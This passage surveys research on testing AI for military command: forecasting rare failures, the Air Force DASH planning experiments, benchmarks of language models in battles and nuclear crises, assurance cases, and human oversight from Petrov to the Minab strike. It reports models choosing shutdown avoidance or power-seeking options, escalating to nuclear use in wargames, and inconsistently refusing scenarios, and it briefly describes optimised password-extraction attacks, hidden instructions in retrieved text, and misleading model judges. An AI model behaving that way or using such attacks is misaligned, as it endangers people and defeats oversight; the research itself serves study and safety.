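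The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, which rose to 86% with 900 test prompts and 90,000 in deployment. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

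The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. Much of this error was in tiny probabilities, because Jones and colleagues measured how likely the model was to produce one exact sentence. The average errors in the probabilities themselves were below two percentage points.

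They also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of five percentage points, but by 14 points when no test case had reached 50%, which is when a forecast is most needed.

A tenfold error may be acceptable when deciding whether a chatbot needs another filter, but in a warning system it could mean one false alarm in a decade instead of one in a century. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test it under a distribution shift, and acknowledge that real adversaries adapt their prompts to the model.

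### When deployment contains something new

Even if test and deployment inputs come from the same source, a test set can miss a rare kind of input. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt type that makes up one in 100 million prompts. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about 100. A trend line fitted to the test results would then describe only the common prompts, and its forecast of failures can be far too low.

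They separated the forecasting error into several parts. One part comes from which scores happen to be in the test set. When the line is fitted to ten scores, this chance variation usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the tail were perfectly straight, a forecast for 100 times as many cases as the test set would, on average, match the worst score expected from about 460 times as many. This overestimate provides a small safety margin and is consistent with the low share of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found.

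Another part of the error comes from the shape of the tail. The forecast is too high if scores climb more slowly than the line, perhaps because they are near a maximum, and too low if they climb faster. Missing a kind of input adds another error, which always lowers the forecast. Chance causes the same kind of error for every model, but the other errors depend on how the particular model behaves.

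Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast the risk that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts put the highest probability of such a reply at about 0.05%, but the highest among 2,050 other prompts from the same set was 3.2%.

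The forecast can also be too high on real prompts. In a separate analysis with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 in deployment, Schwarzer and Niekum found that it was too high on average for four of five risk scores. One of these was a similar offensive-word score for one of the eleven models. Test size and the choice of score matter, and with unfamiliar data an engineer may not know whether the forecast will be too high or too low.

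A better forecasting formula would help only if a system's behavior on common inputs contains some information about its behavior on rare ones. Two warning systems could give identical outputs and risk scores on every ordinary case, yet a rare kind of decoy could fool one 1% of the time and the other 90%. Any forecaster that sees only the ordinary cases must predict the same failure rate for both, so it will be badly wrong about at least one. Real networks can differ in much this way, as McCoy's copies of BERT did on swapped sentences.

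Even a very small difference between test and deployment data can matter. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two data sources can be arbitrarily close by two standard statistical measures and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. A simulator can therefore match reality closely on average and still give no useful limit on the worst result.

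Engineers can instead search for failures, for example by testing many more of the inputs they consider dangerous. This can find failures that random testing would miss. If engineers know how much more often they tested each kind of input than it occurs in deployment, they can correct for the difference and estimate a failure rate. But they can only add kinds of input they have thought of or can find. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous in itself. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can also turn up failures too unusual ever to occur in deployment.

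### Training a model to fail predictably

Since the rare failures depend on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. Their training works as follows:

1. Split a large set of inputs at random into a small part, which serves as the test, and a large part, which stands in for deployment.
2. Use the line from the small part to forecast the highest risk scores in the large part.
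3. Adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and the actual scores.
4. Allow a score to influence the weights only when the adjustment would lower that score.

The last step is necessary because a model could make the forecast more accurate by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without this step, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

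In one of the two main experiments, a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the error itself shrank by a factor of nearly eight. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leak extremely unlikely.

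The other main experiment used a simulated agent that crossed a grid while avoiding traps. Only about 0.15% of the layouts had traps. The new training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training, which aimed only to make the agent perform better. After the researchers used the training data to correct each forecast for consistent errors, the factor rose to 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

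Results on the toxic prompts were more modest. After the first training runs, the models replied to ordinary questions mostly with asterisks, so Schwarzer and Niekum did not count the apparent improvement. A gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Some individual prompts still became riskier.

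This approach could help when engineers have examples of a rare failure but expect many small tests to miss it. It requires enough scored inputs to represent deployment, including rare kinds of input. In a further password experiment, the deployment sets contained stronger prompts than the small test sets, which had only mild ones. Training still cut the squared error by a factor of about 59, but it used samples of the stronger prompts. No one has such samples for the unprecedented parts of a nuclear crisis.

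The largest model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had eight billion parameters, so the method's effect on leading models is unknown. A model may also learn to lower the measured score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked for this by generating 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a four-billion-parameter model. The original version leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained version in none.

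### Predicting average accuracy

Average accuracy in new conditions is easier to predict than the worst failure, because common cases determine the average. An error that occurs once in a million cases changes it by only 0.0001 percentage points. The average can still be very useful to a commander judging whether a recogniser is good enough for a new theatre.

For many kinds of data shift, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on the new data, and plotting one accuracy against the other on a suitable scale gives points close to a straight line. This helpful pattern is called accuracy-on-the-line. Finding the line from accuracy requires correct answers for the new data. Agreement-on-the-line removes that requirement by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer, since agreement often follows nearly the same line as accuracy.

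Suppose, ignoring the change of scale, that pairs of recognisers that agree on 90% of familiar images agree on 70% of images from a new theatre, and that pairs that agree on 80% agree on 50%. The line through these points is

new percentage = 2 × familiar percentage − 110

A recogniser with 95% accuracy on familiar images should then be about 80% accurate in the new theatre. The method needs images from that theatre, though they don't have to be labelled, so a unit can use it after arriving but seldom long before.

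The pattern can also fail when models rely on different shortcuts. In the toy missile-warning example, the rule that scored better in peacetime did worse in war, so anyone who assumed the usual upward line would have chosen the wrong rule.

*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, 2026) investigated whether the course of training could be used to predict a loss of accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Small networks learned to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In the training images, a coloured pixel in the corner gave away the answer. At first, the networks often did about equally well on images with and without the pixel, but a lasting gap in accuracy opened later in many runs.

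A simple predictor used measurements from the previous 100 training steps, such as the network's confidence and how quickly its weights were changing, to predict whether a lasting gap of more than five percentage points would open within the next 200 steps. It was right 74% of the time on new runs, compared with 50% for a predictor that used only how long training had lasted. In runs where no gap appeared, it raised a false alarm at about 3% of the points checked.

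On a different type of network, accuracy fell to 58%, although a version using only confidence and a related measure of uncertainty scored 65%. Monin describes these results as a proof of principle because the networks were tiny and the shortcut was perfectly reliable in the training data. The predictor also learned from runs where Monin had images without the pixel and could measure when the gap opened. An engineer preparing a system for war would need comparable data from wartime conditions to train such an alarm.

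## What tests of AI in command tasks have found

Tests of ordinary size can show how a system handles common problems and how its performance changes with conditions, but they cannot measure one-in-a-million failures. There are still few public tests of AI on command tasks. The US Air Force compared planning software with human staff in 2025, and academic researchers have tested language models on reconstructed battles and simulated nuclear crises.

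### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments on battle management, which means directing aircraft, weapons and sensors during a fight. The experiments were called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. After DASH-1, the Air Force said that AI had sped up planning sevenfold without making more mistakes than people did, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

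For DASH-2 that summer, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that chooses the best available weapon for an identified target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that staff using traditional methods wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, or about 400 times as many per minute. However, some of the AI plans would not have worked. The general described the errors as subtle and blamed the short development time. One example was failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather.

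The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favourable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts could be right, since people also write bad plans, but neither gives an error rate for the staff. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and at that rate 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. The large total is also weak evidence of reliability, because each problem had about 300 solutions, all involving the same target and weapons.

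DASH-3, in September, covered more varied problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. The human planners came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports the official results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. The organisers also watched for hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant statements that a language model presents as fact, and saw none.

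Col. John Ohlund, who directed the work, added several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems. Most knew air operations but not the other fields involved, and one airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. The planners and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company that made the best tool first reworked the spreadsheets and text so its software could process them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

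The headline comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Neither account gives an average for all the tools or the number of plans the Air Force scored. A score of 97% could come from as few as 29 plans with one failure, and a sample that small would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 82% to nearly 100%. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people supplied its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. DASH-3 was therefore a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of sensor error that appeared in DASH-2.

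These caveats do not account for the difference between one minute and 19 minutes. The difference in quality is much less certain and might shrink or reverse if experienced staff worked on familiar problems. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave planners a good foundation.

### Missing and contradictory reports

The DASH-3 tools worked from a prepared briefing, but commanders often have incomplete or conflicting reports. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models under those conditions. Its 136 scenarios were based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and people removed. Each model wrote a course of action, which could earn up to three points for its choice of targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own side.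 The total was divided by ten to give a score between 0 and 1.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.84 on the full briefings. Deleting sentences lowered its score only to 0.82 with 20% of the briefing missing and 0.74 with 40% missing, but to 0.52 with 60% missing. Contradictions lowered the score more than deletions did, to 0.48 when conflicting reports from apparently credible sources replaced 40% of the facts.

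Some of this decline would affect any planner, since one who never learns that a bridge exists cannot send forces to defend it. No human planners took the test, so it does not show whether people would have declined less. According to Li and colleagues, when information was missing, the models generally relied on what remained rather than becoming more cautious or asking for clarification. For example, they compared troop numbers when details of the terrain and nearby civilians had been removed. When reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. These observations come from reading the outputs, and the paper does not report how often each fault occurred.

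Performance with the full briefing also varied by terrain and balance of forces. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities. It scored 0.95 when the forces were roughly equal and 0.76 when one side was more than three times as strong. A commander would have had trouble predicting which scenarios the models would refuse. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict but none set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar.

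Three small models that can run on a laptop scored 0.22 or less. They complied with the laws of war at 31% to 39% of the points where a scenario tested this, compared with 92% for Opus 4.6. Engineers often compress such models to save memory. Compressing one of the three, Llama-3.2-3B, cut its legal compliance from 31% to 7.5%. Its tactical score fell less steeply, from 0.17 to 0.10. A buyer who tested only the full version before fielding the compressed one would miss these declines.

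Three language models, including Opus 4.6, marked the answers, and all three were also among the models tested. When they followed a checklist from human experts, their legal verdicts matched the experts' 85% to 93% of the time on a sample of 27 scenarios. This check supports the legal scores more than the tactical ones. Still, marking errors alone are unlikely to explain the fall from 0.74 to 0.52. The tests date from January and February 2026, and newer models may do better.

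### Training on one scenario or several

Like *WARBENCH*, *Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) changed the test conditions, but it also changed the training. Its task was aerial firefighting, which resembles command because one program has to direct many units as a threat spreads. Every ten simulated minutes, a neural network called a coordinator gave each of ten aircraft a tactic, such as protecting houses or building a line to contain the fire. The coordinator learned by trying actions and receiving a reward for good results, a method called reinforcement learning.

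The researchers trained one coordinator on a scenario based on the 2025 Palisades fire in California, a second on an invented fire in the Pyrenees, and a third on both. Each trained on 150,000 simulated fires. The researchers then tested all three on the same 1,000 fires in each place. For comparison, they tested random tactics and a fixed rule that assigned one type of aircraft to protect towns and the other to protect water sources.

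| Method | Palisades fires contained | Pyrenees fires contained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on Palisades only | 98.1% | 6.2% |
| Trained on Pyrenees only | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| Fixed rule | 87.4% | 7.5% |
| Random tactics | 87.9% | 5.5% |

The coordinator trained on the Palisades scenario looked excellent there but did no better than random tactics in the Pyrenees scenario. The coordinator trained on Pyrenees kept most of its advantage in Palisades. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that almost any tactics work in Palisades, so training there does little to teach a network good ones. A coordinator trained on both scenarios did as well in each as the coordinator trained only on that scenario.

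The researchers then tested all the coordinators on a scenario that was new to them, set on the Greek island of Salamis. They scored each mission from −1 to 1, where 1 means almost no damage and a negative number means that the fire escaped. The coordinator with both kinds of training averaged 0.82, the Pyrenees coordinator 0.79, the fixed rule 0.59 and random tactics 0.42. After 150,000 training fires, the Palisades coordinator averaged 0.38, lower than random tactics.

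Variety within a scenario mattered too. A coordinator trained on Pyrenees fires with a single starting point scored 0.93 on fires that began there, but −0.07 when the starting point varied. One trained with varied starting points scored 0.02 on the varied fires, which is better but still poor. Mixing the two scenarios throughout training also worked better than finishing one before starting the other, perhaps because the network partly forgot the earlier one.

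Every method scored lower when the weather was hotter, drier and windier than in training. In Palisades, the coordinators' scores fell from at least 0.94 to between 0.33 and 0.38. The score for random tactics also fell, to 0.12, which means that harder fires caused much of the decline and that the coordinators' training was still useful.

The simulator supplied perfect information, and every aircraft obeyed its orders, so the study leaves out much of what makes command difficult. The statistical tests compared fires, not repeated training runs. The small gap between 0.82 and 0.79 on Salamis could therefore be due to the random seed, but the gap between 0.82 and 0.38 is hard to explain that way. The results support training on varied and difficult cases. They also show that a high score in the training scenario does little to predict which system will perform well elsewhere.

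### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can check whether a fire escapes, but most questions in a nuclear crisis have no agreed right answer. For nuclear crises, they have therefore mostly studied what language models tend to choose and how stable those choices are.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider, 2024), five models acted as governments in a wargame. All of them escalated in some form, in patterns that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old.

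*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how language models choose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 took part in 90 multi-turn simulated conflicts set in three regions. All three models attacked some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. A measure of expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped early would have understated the harm. Drinkall does not claim that systems adapted for military use would behave like these public models.

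In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) staged 21 crises between two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Then, without seeing the other's choice, each side announced an intention, which could be false, and chose one of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

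In 329 turns, no model gave way to its opponent or withdrew. At most, a model reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

Deadlines had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models without a deadline but only 33% with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75%. The samples are small. These two models met only three times under each condition, and Claude won all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one. Payne also describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline, which an evaluator who had seen only the open-ended games would have missed.

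Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models with many short questions instead of a few long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose restraint, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

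ERNIE 4.5 chose the two nuclear options least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM-4.7 chose them most often, in 23%. Nearly all of GLM-4.7's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose restraint more often than any other model, at 58%, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The benchmark cannot show whether this reflects bias or sensible advice for a state in North Korea's position.

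All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. If every prompt were equally stable, 43% full agreement would mean that the usual answer came up about 85% of the time, and at least four runs would agree on about 83% of prompts. The actual figure is lower, so some prompts must produce much less consistent answers than others.

Part of this variation comes from the test itself, which shuffled the options on every run and used a setting that lets models vary their answers. A less random setting would make the answers more repeatable, but the repeated answer would not necessarily be the best one.

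### The objection that games are not war

A model in a game faces no real consequences, and the rules may push it towards escalation. Each of Payne's games produced a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout, which may have made compromise look like losing. Jensen and colleagues offered a fixed list of options, which may have excluded answers a model would otherwise have given. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. They argue that no one yet knows the source of the escalation. It could be the training text, the wording of a scenario or the rules of the game, and each would need a different remedy.

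Comparisons with people would help separate the effects of the model from those of the game, but they are rare. Jensen and colleagues cite one by Lamparth and others, who gave language models and national-security experts the same US–China crisis, without nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and they changed with the details of the scenario. This makes it harder to attribute escalation entirely to the game, at least for those older models.

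The objection that games are unrealistic is strong against using them to estimate how often a model would start a nuclear war. It is weaker against the findings on instability, because even an unrealistic game can show that a model gives different answers to the same question, or that a deadline changes its behaviour. The objection also applies to reassuring results, since a model that avoids escalation in a game might not do so in a real crisis.

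Matlin (2026) similarly argues in *Position* that open-ended wargames are useful for exposing failures in AI agents that might influence decisions, but cannot establish that an agent is safe. He is particularly concerned about games in which a language model also acts as referee, because the model's words then determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. He thinks no such game should inform plans, doctrine or policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), by Scale AI, which built the nuclear benchmark with CSIS, also opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions.

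### From a test result to a claim about use

A test shows how one version of a system behaved under particular conditions, but a military buyer wants to know how it will behave in service. An assurance case sets out the reasoning that connects the test results to how the system will behave in service. As Richard and colleagues explain, it contains claims about what must hold for the system to be acceptable, evidence from observing the system, and an argument for why that evidence supports those claims.

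In DASH-3, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. This suggests that the tool can quickly draft plans worth reviewing when the data is well prepared and the problems are similar to those in the experiment. It is weaker evidence that the tool would write viable plans in a real operations centre, because the experiment used hand-prepared data, unclassified performance figures and simplified weather, and did not test whether these made an important difference.

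Military procurement often relies on technology readiness levels, a crude summary of a system's maturity that runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They want programmes to show "justified confidence" as well, by gathering evidence from varied and hostile conditions and deciding whether the remaining error rate is tolerable for the job.

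Richard and colleagues examined 240 testing practices described in 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They identified eight assumptions that the practices rely on to infer from test results how a system will behave in service. They concluded that all eight hold less well for AI agents, such as those in the Pentagon's Agent Network.

| Assumption | How agents weaken it |
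| --- | --- |
| Testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each one | An agent builds its actions step by step, so similar requests can lead to very different plans |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | An agent chooses its own sources, and text it retrieves may contain hidden instructions |
| The system's connections to tools and other systems stay within a known set | An agent may gain new tools or helper agents after approval |
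| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, so a small early difference can change the whole result |
| Test evidence stays valid until someone announces a change to the system | An agent's memory can change its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed from test design to use | An agent sets its own sub-goals and may drift from what the commander intended |
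| Tests of the parts help predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents exchange text that they generate as they work, so testers cannot specify these exchanges beforehand |
| A person can understand the system and has the authority and time to stop it | Speed, opacity and changing behaviour make supervision harder |

Richard and colleagues illustrate the assumption about classes of behaviour with an imagined agent that proposes two troop movements. One sends a maintenance unit to a different support area. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before it begins. A tester could reasonably put both in the class "reassign a unit" and check only the harmless one.

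An agent's memory can change its behaviour after testing, and this problem is less visible because the version number stays the same. For example, an agent that tracks ships over successive watches might pass on its own guesses along with real sightings, without marking which is which. The officer taking over would then be relying on a system that no longer behaves as it did in its tests.

Tests of individual agents can also be misleading about how the agents behave together. In one experiment that the paper cites, an attacker got unsafe output less than 3% of the time from either of two models alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. The whole team can be tested instead, but those measurements can be too noisy. The reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

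### Claims that testing may still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim about how an agent system will behave in command and control. They think four narrower kinds of claim are possible if the methods mature.

Testers could claim that an agent is reliable within what the paper calls a bounded mission envelope, meaning a stated role under stated conditions. Developers of driverless cars already list the weather, roads and speeds that a car can handle. The firefighting study shows how much these limits matter, because the Palisades coordinator did very well inside its envelope but worse than random tactics on Salamis. Conditions in war are harder to list than road conditions because an enemy is trying to change them.

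Testers may also be able to recognise a bad plan from how an agent reached it, even if the final answer looks acceptable. They would record the sources, tools and order of steps, then check these against a standard. Someone still has to decide what counts as a mistake in open-ended military reasoning. Language models can do the marking cheaply, but they are easy to mislead. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised these model judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

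Software can enforce some rules while an agent is running. For example, a separate checker could block an order to move a unit until an authorised officer approves it. This is probably the strongest of the four claims, because enforcement does not depend on the agent's judgement. But a checker can enforce only rules that people can state precisely, so it could not enforce an instruction such as "follow the commander's intent".

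Testers can also measure how much an agent's results vary by running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, then checking whether the results stay within a declared range. The five runs per prompt in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* are a simple version of this. If enough independent runs produced no unacceptable plan, testers could also use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the failure rate, but only for that task and starting memory.

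Some of the evidence would have to be collected while the agent is in use. Operators could keep a frozen copy of the version that passed its tests, feed it a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent in use. Richard and colleagues also propose that evidence should expire under defined conditions, and that someone should be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. This arrangement suits a supply-planning agent that works every day much better than one that would matter only in a nuclear crisis.

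Richard and colleagues inferred most of the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods, without running tests. Classified programmes may already have better methods. Richard and colleagues also did not assess how to support the eighth assumption, that a person can supervise the system, because that requires experiments with human operators.

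## Whether a human in the chain catches the error

Military plans for AI usually rely on a person to catch the errors that testing misses. How well this works depends on the information, time and authority that person has. For example, an analyst may have to approve or reject a target that a recogniser has labelled a missile launcher. The label alone shows only whether the answer is plausible, so the analyst needs information from outside the recogniser, such as a recent image from another sensor, and time to compare the two. The analyst also needs to know roughly when the recogniser tends to fail, to decide which targets deserve the closest look. And they need the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. If a commander treats every refusal as a delay, analysts will soon refuse less often.

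The best-known cases of people supervising automated systems in high-stakes command come from nuclear warning centres and air-defence crews between 1960 and 2003, and none involved deep learning. The machines followed rules that people had written, and failed because of faulty inputs, broken parts or situations their designers had not foreseen.

### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 5 October 1960, a new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland detected the moon rising over Norway and reported it, with 99.9% certainty, as a large Soviet missile attack. The radar could not distinguish an echo of its latest pulse from a late echo of an earlier one, so the moon, about 240,000 miles away, appeared to be within missile range. Officers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. No missiles arrived,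 and engineers changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command centres showed a full-scale Soviet attack because a test scenario had entered the live warning system by mistake. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected no launches, and the alert ended after about six minutes.

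A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. It was in the equipment that sent NORAD's warnings to other commands. The equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a phone call in the middle of the night about 220 missiles, then another about 2,200. He was about to inform President Carter when he learned in a final call that it was a false alarm. Bomber crews had already started their engines, but the missile counts kept changing without any pattern, the numbers differed between command centres, and the sensors again showed nothing.

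Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983 when a satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more, with its highest level of confidence. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had only minutes to advise his superiors, and any missiles would still have been beyond the range of ground radars, so the radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. He reported a false alarm because he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and because he did not fully trust the new system. He later said that he had been only about 50% sure, and that another officer on the same shift would probably have passed the warning on.

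In 1979 and 1980, officers could bypass the faulty equipment and check what the sensors had detected. Petrov could not, so he relied on his idea of what a real attack would look like. That idea might have been wrong, because an attacker could start with a few missiles, for example to disable communications before a larger strike.

These cases are weaker evidence for human judgement than they seem, because no nuclear attack has ever followed a warning. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would also have been right every time. The cases show that people can reject false alarms under pressure, but not how often the same people would recognise a real attack.

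### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US units fired the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, in 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi missiles and two were against friendly aircraft mistaken for threats.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The system's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had little access to the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. It also concluded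 that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

On 2 April, Patriot radars tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Paul Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for an attack. But the system was in automatic mode, so this removed the last barrier to firing. The interceptors killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The officer had the authority to prevent the launch but did not realise that the order would cause one.

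*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the initial error, and the units' usual practice was to default to the automatic settings. This is an organisational form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Individual crew members may have been following their training when they trusted the system.

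### What carries over to deep learning

A person supervising a neural network is in much the same position as Petrov or the Patriot crews. The system reports something with high confidence, and the supervisor has little time and needs a source of information that does not share the system's error. Those older cases do not show, however, how often a neural network will be wrong.

Deep learning makes errors harder for people to catch in some ways. A missile count that jumps between 2 and 2,200 looks wrong, but a language model's mistakes can look like competent staff work, as the subtle errors in the DASH-2 plans did. Engineers could trace the earlier false alarms to a cause, such as the moon or a faulty chip, and tell operators what had gone wrong. A network's errors are often much harder to explain. Retraining can also introduce new errors, so operators may have to relearn the system's weaknesses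 after each update.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, puts the death toll at 157 or more, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media put it at 182. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, but it had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base.

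The school had once been inside the base's perimeter. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall was built to separate them sometime between 2013 and 2016. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that US intelligence databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report based on American coverage, US intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

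Commanders also had a more general warning. Cohen's July CNN story, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets and included repeated prompts to reverify the intelligence.

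AI's role is less certain. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review described a cascade of preventable failures, including over-reliance on AI. According to 凤凰网, some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, denied that the company is responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

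Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. In March, former military officials had blamed people instead of AI, because people had maintained the old data that Maven used. These accounts can all be true, since software that ranks targets from an outdated list can recommend a school and a person can then approve it.

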